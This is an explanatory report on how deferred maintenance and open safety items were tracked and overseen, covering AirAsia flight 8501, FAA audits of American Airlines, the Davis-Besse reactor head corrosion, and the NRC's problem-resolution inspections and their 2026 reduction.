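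A repeated fault had a much worse outcome on AirAsia Indonesia flight 8501, which crashed into the Java Sea on 28 December 2014, killing all 162 people on board. In their 2015 final report, investigators from Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee counted 23 problems with the rudder travel limiter in the aircraft's 2014 maintenance records. The limiter restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed. Its electronics had a cracked solder joint, so the fault kept returning at shorter and shorter intervals after mechanics cleared it.

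The warning appeared four times on the last flight. The pilots followed the standard procedure for the first three. Flight recorder data suggested that after the fourth, somebody reset the circuit breakers of the flight augmentation computers, which help to control the rudder. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled, and the crew's response put it into a stall from which they did not recover. The investigators listed the crew's actions as a contributing factor, along with the cracked joint and a way of analysing maintenance data that left the repeated fault unresolved. The limiter fault alone would probably not have caused a crash, but each recurrence created another chance for a crew to respond wrongly.

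Sorting open items by age would have put this fault near the bottom of the list on most days of 2014, whereas ranking faults by how often they had returned to the same aircraft would have put it near the top. Airlines record the information needed for such a ranking, but somebody has to link each new report to the earlier ones.

### Finding the cause at American Airlines

The DOT Office of Inspector General examined American again in *FAA Lacks Effective Oversight Controls To Determine Whether American Airlines Appropriately Identifies* (2021). In 2015, the FAA had begun allowing inspectors to let an airline find the root cause of a violation and propose its own fixes without a penalty, if the airline was willing and able to correct it. The auditors randomly sampled 60 such cases at American from fiscal years 2016 to 2020, which contained 185 maintenance violations.

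FAA inspectors had accepted an analysis that did not identify the true root cause in 171 of the 185 cases (92%). In 50 of these, American gave no cause or restated what had happened. For example, when inspectors found untagged aircraft parts on a paper recycling bin, the airline replied that the parts had been on the bin and that it couldn't determine why. In the other 121, the airline blamed human error. When mechanics overlooked a step in work on cabin doors, American gave the root cause as "complacency of the Supervisor".

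The 92% depends heavily on the auditors' view that human error is never a root cause. Established industry practice supports that view, but the FAA guidance they cited dates from October 2020, after the period they sampled. On a more lenient standard, the airline failed to give a cause in 50 of 185 violations, or 27%. There is still a good argument for the stricter standard. Record-keeping errors appeared in 29 of the 60 cases, and correcting people one at a time is unlikely to stop a mistake that so many of them make.

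The auditors also found that FAA inspectors had closed 20 of American's 394 proposed corrective actions before the airline could have carried them out. In one case, an inspector recorded that the FAA had validated the fixes, although 8 of the 19 fixes would not be complete for up to five and a half months. FAA guidance at the time allowed inspectors to close a case early if they kept a separate record open for a follow-up inspection. When the auditors asked, inspectors couldn't tell from their database whether those follow-up inspections had taken place. The early closures were only 5% of the total, but a count of open cases would have missed all of them.

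One aircraft flew for 877 days with an inoperable emergency evacuation slide before American Airlines reported it to the FAA. That is more than seven times the 120 days allowed in category D. A repair deadline runs from the day somebody records the defect, so it doesn't limit how long an aircraft can fly with an unrecorded one. American then rated the risk as moderate, so a director could approve the plan for dealing with it. The auditors noted that choosing a different category on the airline's form could have raised the rating to serious and sent the decision to a vice president.

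### Fixes that the regulator owes

The FAA also receives requests for safety fixes, and it can leave them unfinished for years. The NTSB can recommend a change after an accident but can't order one. It publishes its recommendations in an online database with the status of each. The Department of Transportation has 90 days by law to respond to a recommendation, and the board then judges the response. While a recommendation is open, its status shows whether the board finds the response acceptable. The board, not the FAA, decides when to close a recommendation, and can label it "Closed—Unacceptable Action" if it gives up on getting an adequate fix. This label shows that the problem wasn't adequately fixed, whereas closing an item at a nuclear plant usually implies that the work is done or no longer necessary.

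This system sets a deadline only for the reply, so fixes can take years. In 2004 the board recommended a directive on a windshield heating fault in several Boeing models that could fill the cockpit with smoke and crack or shatter the glass. The FAA proposed the directive in March 2008, and its acting head promised to issue it by 31 July 2008, but the FAA still hadn't done so in December 2009. Officials attributed the delay partly to the need for technical data from Boeing.

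Without a directive, the repair was voluntary. Boeing had sent airlines instructions for the 757 in 2006, and American planned to do the inspections. But the engineer drafting the internal order left the company, and nobody released it. Mechanics never received the work cards, so the job could not appear as overdue on their lists.

*Aircraft Maintenance* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, examined new directives that required extensive repairs to ageing aircraft at a time when airlines were competing for hangar space and parts. It recommended that the FAA require periodic reports from US airlines. Each report would include a repair schedule for every ageing aircraft, evidence that the airline had hangar space and had ordered the parts, and a description of any obstacles. It would also state how many aircraft the airline had repaired, how many it had disposed of and how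 many it still had to repair. The FAA could then have seen months in advance that an airline was going to miss a deadline.

The FAA collected the information once but declined to do so regularly, saying it had other ways to ensure compliance. GAO lists the recommendation as "Closed – Not Implemented" and a companion proposal, for twice-yearly progress reports to Congress, as implemented. The FAA had issued a summary in October 1992, but GAO considered it severely limited because it did not describe compliance by individual airlines or aircraft.

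## The deferred inspections and modification at Davis-Besse

In March 1990, engineers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio asked for access holes in the steel enclosure on top of the reactor, so staff could inspect and clean the metal underneath. The plant's managers cancelled the job once and postponed it several times. It was still outstanding in March 2002, when workers found that acid had eaten away the structural steel in one area and left only a thin lining. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue in US commercial nuclear power since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

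### How acid ate through the reactor head

The fuel in Davis-Besse's reactor is cooled by water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. A domed steel lid called the head, 18 feet across and weighing 80 tons, closes the top of the reactor vessel. Sixty-nine metal tubes called nozzles pass through the head, and most hold the drives for the control rods.

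The alloy used for the nozzles can crack slowly when under stress in hot water. If a crack goes through a nozzle wall, water can escape into the narrow gap between the nozzle and the head. Most of it flashes to steam and leaves boric acid behind. Dry boric acid does little harm to a hot steel head, but a steady leak keeps the acid wet. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, tests of nozzle leakage indicated that boric acid solutions could corrode steel at about 4 inches a year.

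On 5 March 2002, workers were repairing cracked nozzle number 3 when their machining tool unexpectedly rotated. The nozzle had tilted and was resting against its neighbour. When the workers removed it and washed off the acid, they saw a cavity covering 20 to 30 square inches. The acid had gone through 6.63 inches (17 cm) of carbon steel and stopped at the stainless steel lining.

The lining was between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick and had bulged upward by about 0.12 inches, according to the NRC's inspection report (2002). The designers had included it to resist corrosion, not to hold pressure. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped from the reactor. According to GAO, the core would probably have melted if the backup safety systems had also failed.

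The plant's operator was the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC). Its root cause report, *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), concludes that the lining would not have been expected to fail in the condition in which workers found it in March 2002. But nobody had known about the cavity, so nobody would have stopped the reactor before the cavity grew larger.

### Twelve years without access holes

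The enclosure, called the service structure, surrounded the control rod drives. Inside it, a layer of insulation sat only about 2 inches above the top of the head. Anyone who wanted to see the steel had to look through small drainage openings around the bottom edge, which staff called mouse holes.

Above the insulation, a bolted flange joins each nozzle to its control rod drive. The flange gaskets had leaked acid at every plant of this Babcock & Wilcox design, and it dripped through the insulation onto the head. So for more than ten years, staff who found acid on the head could attribute it to the familiar flange leaks rather than a cracked nozzle.

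The March 1990 request followed an inspection that found boric acid on the head. The request noted that the acid could damage the head, which was carbon steel. Crystal River, a Florida plant of the same design, cut its own openings that year. Its staff needed two ten-hour shifts to machine nine 12-inch-wide holes, and then removed half a wheelbarrow of boric acid. They had tried to clean the head through the mouse holes in the early 1980s and failed, because they couldn't reach or see all of it.

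The history attached to FENOC's report records what happened to the request at Davis-Besse:

| Date | Who decided | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | Review group | Refuse a request to cancel the job, but leave it without a budget | Look at it again after the 1993 shutdown |
| September 1993 | Not recorded | Cancel the job | Better cameras made the holes unnecessary, and cleaning had succeeded at the last three shutdowns |
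| July 1994 | Not recorded | Approve a new request for design and budget | Staff couldn't inspect or clean the whole head |
| March to June 1995 | Review group, at the plant engineering manager's request, and a second committee | Leave the matter undecided | Wait for information from other plants on whether the benefit justified $250,000 |
| January and February 1997 | Both committees | Move the job to the 2000 shutdown | No new information from other plants |
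| September 1998 | Both committees | Move it to the 2002 shutdown | No failures at other plants, and dry acid wouldn't corrode the head |
| September 2000 | Review group | Recommend moving it to the shutdown after 2002 | The company planned to replace the head and the enclosure then |

These reasons may not be complete. When GAO reviewed the case, NRC investigators and the Department of Justice were still looking into what the company had known about the condition of the head.

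Some of the recorded reasons were weak even at the time. In June 1992, staff argued for cancelling the modification because cleaning had succeeded at the last two shutdowns. In September they resubmitted the request and claimed three successful cleanings, although the plant had not shut down for refuelling in between. Workers cleaned the reactor head in the spring of 1993, but nobody could verify the result because the head was already back on the reactor. The plant cancelled the modification six months later, citing three successful cleanings.

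FENOC later explained that staff had thought the holes unnecessary in 1993 because they didn't believe the nozzles were likely to crack. The 1993 entry doesn't mention this reason, but it is plausible, because a 1992 industry ranking had put nozzles 1 to 5 in the plant's least susceptible group, with a low probability of failure within 40 years. In 2002, ultrasonic tests confirmed cracks in five nozzles, four of which were in that group.

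Waiting for other plants also made some sense, because several plants of the same design had run for longer and engineers expected their nozzles to crack first. By 1994, however, all but one of those plants had cut the openings, so their staff could inspect the reactor heads properly. Davis-Besse was relying on their results to judge a head that its own staff couldn't see.

The fullest argument about the delay took place in the meetings of September 1998. At one of them, somebody, apparently the plant manager, asked why the job should wait until 2002. Staff answered that the issue had been around since 1994, that the source of the reactor's leakage was known and wasn't on the head, and that they had inspected any acid on the head. They also said that the acid was dry and corrosion was not an issue. The minutes of the same meeting record that less than half of the head was accessible. On 1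 September, the day the review group recommended doing the job in 2002, staff had found a nut missing from a valve elsewhere in the reactor's cooling system. They eventually traced the loss to boric acid corrosion.

The last deferral looks the most reasonable, since there is little point in cutting holes in an enclosure the company is about to replace. But when the engineers left acid on the head in April 2000, the plan was to cut the openings in 2002 and then clean the head completely. Five months later the review group recommended postponing the openings again.

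### What inspectors could see through the mouse holes

Inspectors put a camera on a pole through the mouse holes, but the curve of the head blocked their view of its centre. All three nozzles with cracks right through the wall, numbers 1, 2 and 3, were in that central area.

In 1996 the camera showed most of the head but stopped two or three nozzles short of the top. The acid in view was mostly white and powdery. In 1998 an engineer saw fist-sized clumps, some of them red, and had a crew vacuum up what they could reach. FENOC's investigators later watched the video with him and concluded that the camera's short focal length, the curve of the head and the low insulation had created an optical illusion. Inspectors had probably thought they were looking at the top when they were one or two nozzles away.

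By April 2000, rust-coloured acid had flowed out of the mouse holes and blocked many of the holes on one side. Workers used crowbars on the deposits and reported that they were as hard as rock. The engineer in charge, who was new to the plant, then had the head sprayed with pressurised hot water. The job was planned to take 30 worker-hours but took 282, and the workers received about 16 times the planned radiation dose.

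Some acid remained, but the head was due back on the reactor during the next shift. The shutdown managers agreed that further cleaning wasn't worth the time and radiation exposure. Nobody evaluated in writing whether the plant could safely run for two more years with acid on the head.

### How staff closed the boric acid reports

While the committees were postponing the holes, staff kept reporting acid through the plant's corrective action programme. In 1991 they found an excessive amount of acid on the head and 21 leaking flanges, and repaired 15 of the flanges. They found 15 leaking flanges in 1993 and eight in 1994. Most of these reports had a satisfactory answer because replacing gaskets fixed leaking flanges, though it couldn't stop a leak from a cracked nozzle.

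A report from March 1994 concerned the inspections. In 1993, the Babcock & Wilcox plant owners had argued that cracked nozzles posed no near-term danger, because staff would inspect the head at every refuelling and see the acid long before it did serious damage. An engineer noticed that somebody had marked this inspection complete in Davis-Besse's tracking system when it should have been a recurring task.

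Staff closed his report without restoring the task. They said the plant had made no commitment to the NRC, the manufacturer had dropped the need for enhanced inspections, and the existing boric acid programme covered the matter. The manufacturer's successor later told FENOC's investigators that it had never changed the 1993 evaluation. For the reactor head, the boric acid programme covered leaking flanges but did not mention cracked nozzles. The plant therefore relied on a safety argument that assumed an inspection its procedures didn't require.

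In April 1996 an engineer reported patches of acid on the head, with rust-coloured stains near one nozzle. The response supported cutting the access holes, so the report stayed open pending that work. By September 1998 it was one of the ten oldest open reports of its kind at the plant.

The two most important reports date from April 2000, and staff ranked both as routine. One described heavy red-brown deposits that weren't there in 1998, and the attached checklist recommended a detailed inspection. The person who answered it blamed leaking flanges and didn't evaluate corrosion. The other was supposed to cover the effect of the acid on the head. A supervisor signed off on an answer that said workers had removed the deposits and seen no damage, but didn't mention the remaining acid.

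FENOC's investigators couldn't check how staff had completed the boric acid checklists in 2000. The procedure didn't require anyone to keep them, and neither the engineer nor the programme's owner could find copies.

Other evidence had been accumulating in the containment building, which houses the reactor:

- Boric acid clogged the air coolers, and staff cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. They blamed a leaking safety valve arrangement, but two more cleanings followed after they fixed it.
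- Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted about a month. By November 2001 staff were changing them roughly every other day.
- In July 1999 a laboratory found iron oxide on the filters and concluded that it came from corrosion. The report on this never established which piece of metal was corroding.

Staff handled each symptom separately, and nobody asked whether one leak could explain them all. FENOC doubts that connecting the symptoms would necessarily have led anyone to the head in time, since coolers and filters can clog for several reasons. That is fair for each symptom alone, but the combination of rust in the air and rust-coloured acid on the head is harder to attribute to a leaking flange, because water from a flange wouldn't have touched any carbon steel on its way out.

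### The dispute over 31 December 2001

In the spring of 2001, the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its nozzles. These are more dangerous than cracks running along a nozzle because the nozzle could break off and leave a hole in the reactor. In August the NRC issued a bulletin asking the operators of similar plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FENOC wanted to do it during the refuelling shutdown planned for about the end of March 2002.

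FENOC sent the NRC the results of earlier examinations and a risk assessment, and argued that the reactor could run safely until then. The NRC's own record gave this argument some support, because the agency had said since 1993, and as recently as December 1999, that nozzle cracking wasn't an immediate safety concern. The bulletin was a request, so missing its date did not in itself break a rule. Waiting three months would presumably have saved the company the cost of an additional shutdown.

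The case for an immediate shutdown rested mainly on findings at the other Babcock & Wilcox plants. By the end of November 2001, inspections had found cracked nozzles at all of them, and cracks running around a nozzle at all but one. Davis-Besse also had no clean inspection of its own, since its staff had recorded in July that the earlier inspections were partial and had found acid. The NRC prepared an order that would have required the plant to shut down by 31 December.

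After further meetings, the NRC accepted 16 February 2002, 47 days after the date in its bulletin and about six weeks before the date FENOC wanted. In return, the company agreed to examine every nozzle with more than a camera and to take interim measures to reduce the risk of a nozzle failing. Plant logs show that operators lowered the average temperature of the cooling water from 582°F to 574°F in mid-December. This was probably one of the measures, because nozzles crack faster at higher temperatures.

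GAO found several faults in how the NRC had reached this decision:

- The agency had no guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant, so it used guidance written for changes to a licence.
- Its staff initially concluded that the plant did not meet several of the safety factors in that guidance, and GAO couldn't tell whether or how this had changed.
- It gave no written rationale for more than a year.
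- Its risk estimate was too low, and even so exceeded the level that the agency generally accepts.
- It did not analyse the uncertainty in the estimate. GAO's consultants thought that such an analysis would have shown the estimate to be of questionable value.

GAO said it couldn't judge whether the decision was reasonable because NRC had documented so little. But NRC's handling of the risk estimate is hard to defend. If NRC lets a plant keep running when the estimate is above the accepted limit, it needs to explain what outweighed the risk, and it had not written that down.

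The 47 days probably made little difference to the size of the cavity. Even at 4 inches a year, the acid would have removed about half an inch of steel in that time, while FENOC estimated the leak had lasted at least three or four years. The more serious consequence was that the reactor ran for 47 more days with little besides the lining holding the pressure over the cavity.

The bulletin, like the argument between the NRC and the company, was about whether a nozzle might break off. Neither party knew that much of the steel beside nozzle 3 was gone, so they aimed their interim measures at the risk of a nozzle breaking off.

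### What a list of old items would have shown

If a manager at Davis-Besse had received a list of all open items at the end of 1996, sorted by age, it would have included the second request for access holes, which was two years and seven months old. It would also have included the April report of rust-stained acid, which had gone unanswered for eight months because staff couldn't work out how much acid there was. The list would have omitted the original 1990 request, which the plant had cancelled, and the missing inspection task, because staff had closed the report about it. Anyone who connected the two requests for holes would have seen that the problem was almost seven years old.

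In June 2000 the same list would have looked worse. The second request was six years old, and the 1996 report, if still open, was four. The plant had tentatively scheduled the holes for the 1998 shutdown, so the job was about two years late against its original date. It wasn't late against its current date in 2002, so an overdue count based on current dates would have left it out.

The two reports from April 2000 contained the best evidence of damage, but they would have been near the bottom of the list because they were only weeks old and ranked as routine. They would have disappeared from the list once staff closed them. The iron oxide on the filters would have been listed only while that report was open, with nothing to link it to the head.

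A good list would therefore have led a manager to the deferred access holes, though not to the corrosion, and that could have been enough to limit the damage. FENOC counts the deferral as a contributing cause because the cavity took years to develop after the leak began. It thinks the nozzles started leaking two to four operating cycles, of about two years each, before 2002. Holes cut in 1998 or 2000 would probably have let staff clean the head and see where new acid was coming from. Staff would still have had to inspect the head, and in the 1990s nobody routinely scheduled those inspections.

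The committees knew in September 1998 how old the problem was. The minutes twice list closing one of the ten oldest reports as a reason to cut the holes. Both committees agreed that the job should go ahead but put it off for another two years, from the 2000 shutdown to the one in 2002. A senior manager asked the right question and got a confident answer, but nobody seems to have asked how staff could have inspected acid on the part of the head they couldn't see.

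A list of old items may not prompt action by itself. Davis-Besse lacked a rule that made a long delay harder to approve. FENOC's investigators found that the plant had deferred cutting the holes without a technical evaluation. If a second postponement had required a written evaluation by an engineer outside the project, that engineer would have had to show that the acid on the head was dry, and would have found that half of the head could not be seen. A manager might still have accepted the risk, but would have known that nobody had checked whether the acid was dry.

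### Why the NRC's task force thought the damage was preventable

The NRC set up a task force to examine its own part in the event, and the task force concluded that the event had been preventable. It gave three reasons why nobody had prevented it:

- The NRC, the plant and the industry had not adequately reviewed and followed up experience from other plants.
- The plant had not made sure that safety problems received appropriate attention.
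- The NRC had not brought together the information it already had when it assessed the plant's safety.

Plants had been reporting damage from this kind of leak for more than 30 years. In 1991, Bugey 3, a French plant, found a leaking nozzle in its reactor vessel head. In 1993, the industry and the NRC considered whether an undetected nozzle leak could corrode the head. They decided it was unlikely because they expected staff to notice the leak first.

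In their evaluation from that year, the owners assumed that a leaking nozzle could remove at most 1.07 cubic inches of steel a year. At that rate, a cavity with an area of 20 square inches through the full thickness of the head, or about 130 cubic inches, would have taken more than a century to form. The real cavity narrowed towards the bottom, but even half that volume would have taken about 60 years. The NRC had test results that pointed to much faster corrosion, but few of its staff knew about them.

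Operators at several plants also knew about leaks but put off repairing them or checking the metal because they assumed that corrosion would be negligible. The NRC task force counted at least two such cases at Davis-Besse before 2002. The 1998 decision therefore looks more like part of a habit of using estimated corrosion rates as a reason not to check the metal than like an isolated mistake.

NRC inspectors also had some of the evidence. During the 2000 shutdown, the inspector based at the plant was shown rust and boric acid on the head. According to GAO, inspectors also knew about the clogged air monitors, but they didn't realise what these signs could mean and didn't fully report them. The agency considered the company a good performer while the corrosion was probably under way, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. NRC officials told GAO that even if the inspectors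 had reported everything, the agency would have acted only if it had considered the signs a significant safety concern.

### The NRC's own unfinished fixes

In 1988 the NRC told plants to set up programmes to control boric acid corrosion. Davis-Besse replied without committing to inspect the head or remove acid from it. After an audit in February 1990, the NRC accepted the plant's programme and considered the issue closed. The first request for access holes came about six weeks later.

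In 1993 the agency suggested that the industry consider better equipment for detecting small leaks while a reactor is running. The plants never installed detection systems designed for nozzle leaks. The suggestion was not binding and had no due date, so a count of overdue fixes would not have included it.

The task force made 51 recommendations in September 2002. The NRC acted on some of them fairly quickly, such as by requiring plants to examine their reactor vessel heads more thoroughly and by changing its inspection guidance and training. But GAO reported that more than half of the agency's planned actions were still not implemented as of March 2004, and that a shortage of resources could hinder the remaining work. A year and a half isn't long for changes to regulation, so the figure alone doesn't show that the NRC was neglecting the work.

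GAO was more worried that the NRC had no plans to improve how it spotted early signs of declining safety at a plant, decided whether a plant should shut down, or monitored the actions taken after an incident. The NRC rejected GAO's recommendations on the first two, so those fixes never joined its backlog.

Before 2002, the NRC and GAO had both found problems in the NRC's programmes that later contributed to the events at Davis-Besse. In May 2004, two months after the NRC allowed the reactor to restart, GAO reported that those problems persisted.

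## How the US nuclear regulator inspects a plant's open items

NRC inspectors choose some of a plant's open items, read the records and judge whether the plant dealt with those problems properly. They don't add up all the open items and compare the total with a limit. Resident inspectors, who are stationed at the plant, share this work with colleagues from the NRC's regional offices.

Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) follow Inspection Procedure 71152, whose current version took effect on 1 September 2026. It requires routine checks during other inspections, a trend review twice a year, at least seven in-depth follow-ups a year and a team inspection every three years.

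### Routine checks and trend reviews

Inspectors spend most of their time at a plant on particular subjects, such as fire protection or equipment testing. The NRC expects them to spend 10% to 15% of those hours checking how the plant handles problems in the same area. For instance, an inspector who sees water dripping from a valve would look for a report of the leak in the plant's records. If there isn't one, the inspector needs to find out whether staff missed the leak or decided it wasn't worth recording.

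In the trend reviews, inspectors look for repeated or related problems that may point to something more serious. The NRC suggests about a dozen sources, including the corrective action backlog, lists of repeat repairs, audit reports and the workarounds that operators use when equipment doesn't function properly. Inspectors therefore read the backlog mainly for patterns, such as the same fault in six valves. A doubling of the backlog would arguably be a trend too, but the NRC doesn't say how fast a backlog can grow before inspectors should object.

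### Follow-ups and the team inspection

In the in-depth follow-ups, inspectors check whether the finished or planned fix matches the seriousness of the problem. They have 90 to 110 hours a year for seven to nine problems, or about 12 hours each. Twelve hours is probably enough to read the history of one deferred repair and talk to the people who postponed it, but the sample is very small. If a plant recorded 3,000 problems in a year, seven follow-ups would cover about one in 430.

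The NRC tells inspectors to choose problems by risk and suggests such problems as old work orders and damage that gets worse with age. Inspectors can use some of the seven to examine the plant's audits, its use of lessons from other plants or the accuracy of the performance data it sends to the NRC, instead of repairs.

The team inspection takes two inspectors about a week. Beforehand, they can ask for lists of work orders, problem reports and temporary modifications issued since the last team inspection, along with the plant's own performance measures. For some of their samples, they must search at least five years of records. The NRC recommends this longer search for problems such as pipe erosion, ageing electronics and boric acid deposits.

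A five-year search is long enough to reveal a repair that a plant has put off through two or three refuelling shutdowns, but it can miss the start of a long delay. At Davis-Besse, a five-year search in 2000 could have found the deferrals of 1997 and 1998, but not the original request of 1990.

The team then writes a conclusion on how well the plant finds, ranks and corrects problems. According to NRC's *Guidance for Problem Identification and Resolution Inspection Reports* (2026), inspectors should support a negative conclusion with examples of specific failings. To base a negative conclusion on a long backlog, the team would probably have to find items in it that the plant had handled badly.

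### What inspectors ask about a late fix

When a fix is late, the NRC has inspectors check whether the delay is appropriate for the problem's safety significance and whether the plant evaluated the delay, including any interim measures or alternative fixes.

Suppose an inspector picked the leaking valve in December, with the old packing still in place. The inspector would ask whether anyone had assessed the risk of running until the next shutdown, and whether operators had actually measured the drip every week. Good answers could satisfy the inspector even though the item was overdue. If a manager had instead moved the due date to next year without any evaluation, the plant could do badly on an item its tracking system listed as on time.

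The NRC is less tolerant of late action when the problem is significant. A single late action counts against the plant if it was meant to stop a significant problem from recurring and the delay led to a safety-significant finding. For lesser problems, the NRC's example of poor performance is a plant that repeatedly deferred actions without evaluating the deferrals and was left with unnecessary risk. One such deferral might still violate Criterion XVI, but it probably wouldn't lead the inspection team to criticise the whole programme.

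The procedure sets no maximum number or age for open items. It does set thresholds for allegations, which are safety complaints that workers and others bring to the NRC. For example, inspectors should take note if a plant's allegations jump to twice the industry average or stay above three times the average for two years. The NRC can compare plants on allegations because it receives them directly, whereas each plant has some freedom over what goes into its backlog. This difference is a reasonable argument against a fixed limit on open items. The drawback of having no limit is that the outcome of an inspection depends heavily on which items the inspectors choose and how strict they are.

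### Why inspectors ask whether staff feel free to report problems

Inspectors who work from a plant's records can miss problems that its staff never reported, so they also look at whether people feel free to raise concerns. The NRC calls a workplace where people feel free to do so a "safety conscious work environment."

Inspectors interview mostly non-supervisory staff from several departments, and contractors who have been at the site for at least six months. Everyone in a focus group must be at the same supervisory level, presumably so that nobody has to speak in front of their supervisor. Suggested questions include whether entering a problem is worth the time, whether a supervisor has to approve the entry, and how managers react when a safety concern delays the schedule.

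Staff may keep quiet about problems for reasons other than fear of punishment. The NRC warns inspectors about staff who don't report problems because they are already overworked, or because the plant never properly fixed earlier ones. Both reasons are more likely to apply at a plant with a large backlog. The backlog may then stop growing because staff have given up reporting problems.

An earlier version of the procedure, NRC's *Identification and Resolution of Problems* (2001), covered this more directly. Its suggested questions include why someone might avoid the corrective action programme, with "trying to keep numbers down" as one possible reason. Inspectors could also ask about unofficial tracking lists that staff kept because they thought the official system didn't work. The current questions still cover informal ways of dealing with problems, but not the pressure to keep numbers down.

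### The backlog requirement that the NRC deleted

Inspectors also had to consider the maintenance backlog as a whole until the NRC deleted the requirement to inspect the "collective risk of maintenance backlog" in the revision dated 6 March 2001. Workers found the cavity at Davis-Besse on 5 March 2002.

Collective risk is the combined danger from all the unfinished jobs, which can be greater than it appears when each job is reviewed separately. For example, a plant might have separately good reasons to put off work on a backup pump and on the generator that powers the main pump in an emergency. If it puts off both, a power cut could leave it with neither pump.

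The NRC's revision history gives no specific reason for the deletion, though one aim of the revision was to remove duplication. The 2001 text doesn't mention backlogs. Inspectors still had to review a plant's reasons for extending due dates and check that it had interim measures for slow repairs, but they did this problem by problem.

The old requirement probably wouldn't have exposed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, because the access holes were a design modification rather than maintenance, and staff had closed the most important reports of acid. But removing the requirement left inspectors with no instruction in this procedure to consider the combined effect of a plant's delays.

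In January 2002 the NRC also changed the team inspection from an annual inspection of about 210 hours to one every two years, with three to six separate follow-ups a year. In September 2003, after its Davis-Besse task force reported, the agency strengthened the routine reviews and added reviews, every two years, of long-standing problems and of lessons from other plants. In the current text, the agency still marks the five-year search as a commitment from that revision.

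The idea of collective risk partly returned in 2006, when inspectors began to review the cumulative effect of operator workarounds. The review covers only faults that operators have to work around, not the whole maintenance backlog. The NRC moved the requirement to a different procedure in 2015.

The October 2023 revision drew on lessons from Browns Ferry in Alabama and Fort Calhoun in Nebraska. At Browns Ferry, an emergency cooling valve failed to open in 2010. The NRC rated the finding Red, its most serious grade, because the valve had probably been broken for a long time without anyone noticing. Fort Calhoun shut down for refuelling in April 2011, had a flood and an electrical fire that June, and didn't restart until December 2013. The NRC doesn't spell out the lessons in its revision history, but it did add guidance on how to judge whether a plant's programme works. A review of open items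 alone would probably have missed the Browns Ferry valve, since nobody knew it needed repair.

### The cut in inspection hours in 2026

In early 2026 the NRC's staff proposed to drop the regular team inspection. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, the NRC's executive director for operations asked the agency's five commissioners to merge it into the annual follow-ups and give the work to resident inspectors (King, 2026). Regional offices could still send a team to a plant whose programme worried them.

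King cited as evidence the 972 findings that inspectors had made under this procedure in ten years, more than under any other. Twelve were White, and none of those came from the team inspection.

The commissioners approved most of the wider plan in March but kept a smaller version of the team inspection, which the staff had described in NRC's *Other Options Considered for the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program Revision*. In *Staff Requirements*, Herrera (2026) passed on their instructions to hold it every three years, use two fewer inspectors and examine only the corrective action programme. Audits, lessons from other plants and the reporting climate became optional subjects for the annual follow-ups, where any time inspectors spend on them leaves less for late repairs.

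The team inspection has shrunk again since then. In *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, Obadina and Siwy gave it 105 to 121 hours. They presented this as an increase from zero to 35 hours a year, apparently because they were comparing it with King's proposal rather than the existing inspection. In September the NRC cut the budget to between 64 and 81 hours to fit a one-week visit.

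The NRC version of 2023 gives the earlier budget. For a plant with two reactors, the hours per year compare as follows:

| Part of the inspection | 2023 version | Since 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend reviews | About 20 | 20 to 24 |
| In-depth follow-ups | About 74, for 4 to 8 problems | 90 to 110, for 7 to 9 problems |
| Team inspection, averaged over its cycle | About 125 (250 every two years) | 21 to 27 (64 to 81 every three years) |
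| Total | About 219 | 131 to 161 |

The extra time for follow-ups replaces only about a quarter of the hours lost from the team inspection, and the total falls by about a third. Time for routine checks will shrink too, because it is a share of the hours that inspectors spend on other subjects. Under King's proposal, those hours fell from 1,691 to 1,080 a year, so at 10% to 15%, routine checks would drop from roughly 170–250 hours to 110–160.

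#### The case for fewer hours

The NRC justified the wider cuts by citing the industry's record, the 2024 ADVANCE Act and an executive order of May 2025. The cuts reduce regular inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes "right-size our oversight program".

King reported that the annual number of events and equipment failures that could have been steps towards a serious accident fell by about 60% over 25 years. By King's figures, emergency shutdowns since 2020 have run at about half the rate of the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise, and findings of White or worse have been about 70% less common since 2015 than before. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* (King's paper), Weaver agreed that this record justified less oversight.

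The figures are good evidence that US reactors run better than they did in 2000, but weaker evidence that they need less inspection, because they improved while the NRC was inspecting them more. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, also objected to King's suggestion that inspection hours had hardly changed since 2000. Hours peaked near 2,400 a year per site between 2007 and 2012, then fell to about 2,000. The decline could help King's case, though, since serious findings became rarer even as hours fell.

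The industry had asked for less oversight, citing its performance, and fewer visits also cost plants less. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls the changes the most substantial since the present system began in April 2000. During an earlier attempt at revision in 2019, NEI's president told Power Technology that she applauded the NRC staff's effort to re-evaluate a "decades-old" process.

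#### The case for keeping an outside team

Crowell thought that King had judged the team inspection by the wrong measure. The inspection is meant to assess, before a serious problem develops, whether a plant's programme works, so a lack of White findings doesn't show that the inspection has failed. This seems right, because many White findings follow an equipment failure, which resident inspectors investigate at the time. A team that comes every other year will therefore rarely be the first to record one. But Crowell accepted that the inspection had grown too broad, because the NRC kept adding lessons from past events to it.

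*Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* argues for keeping the team because outsiders bring a fresh view of a plant's programme that resident inspectors wouldn't. Residents also have limited capacity to take over the team's work. The NRC reported that seven resident offices fell below 90% of their intended staffing in 2025, although this was an improvement on previous years.

The commissioners also worried about the NRC's current plan to have inspectors record a finding only when a problem has had some "actual impact". For most safety equipment, this means the equipment was inoperable or unavailable. If a fault reduces the safety margin but leaves the equipment operable, inspectors will treat the fault as minor, though the plant must still correct it.

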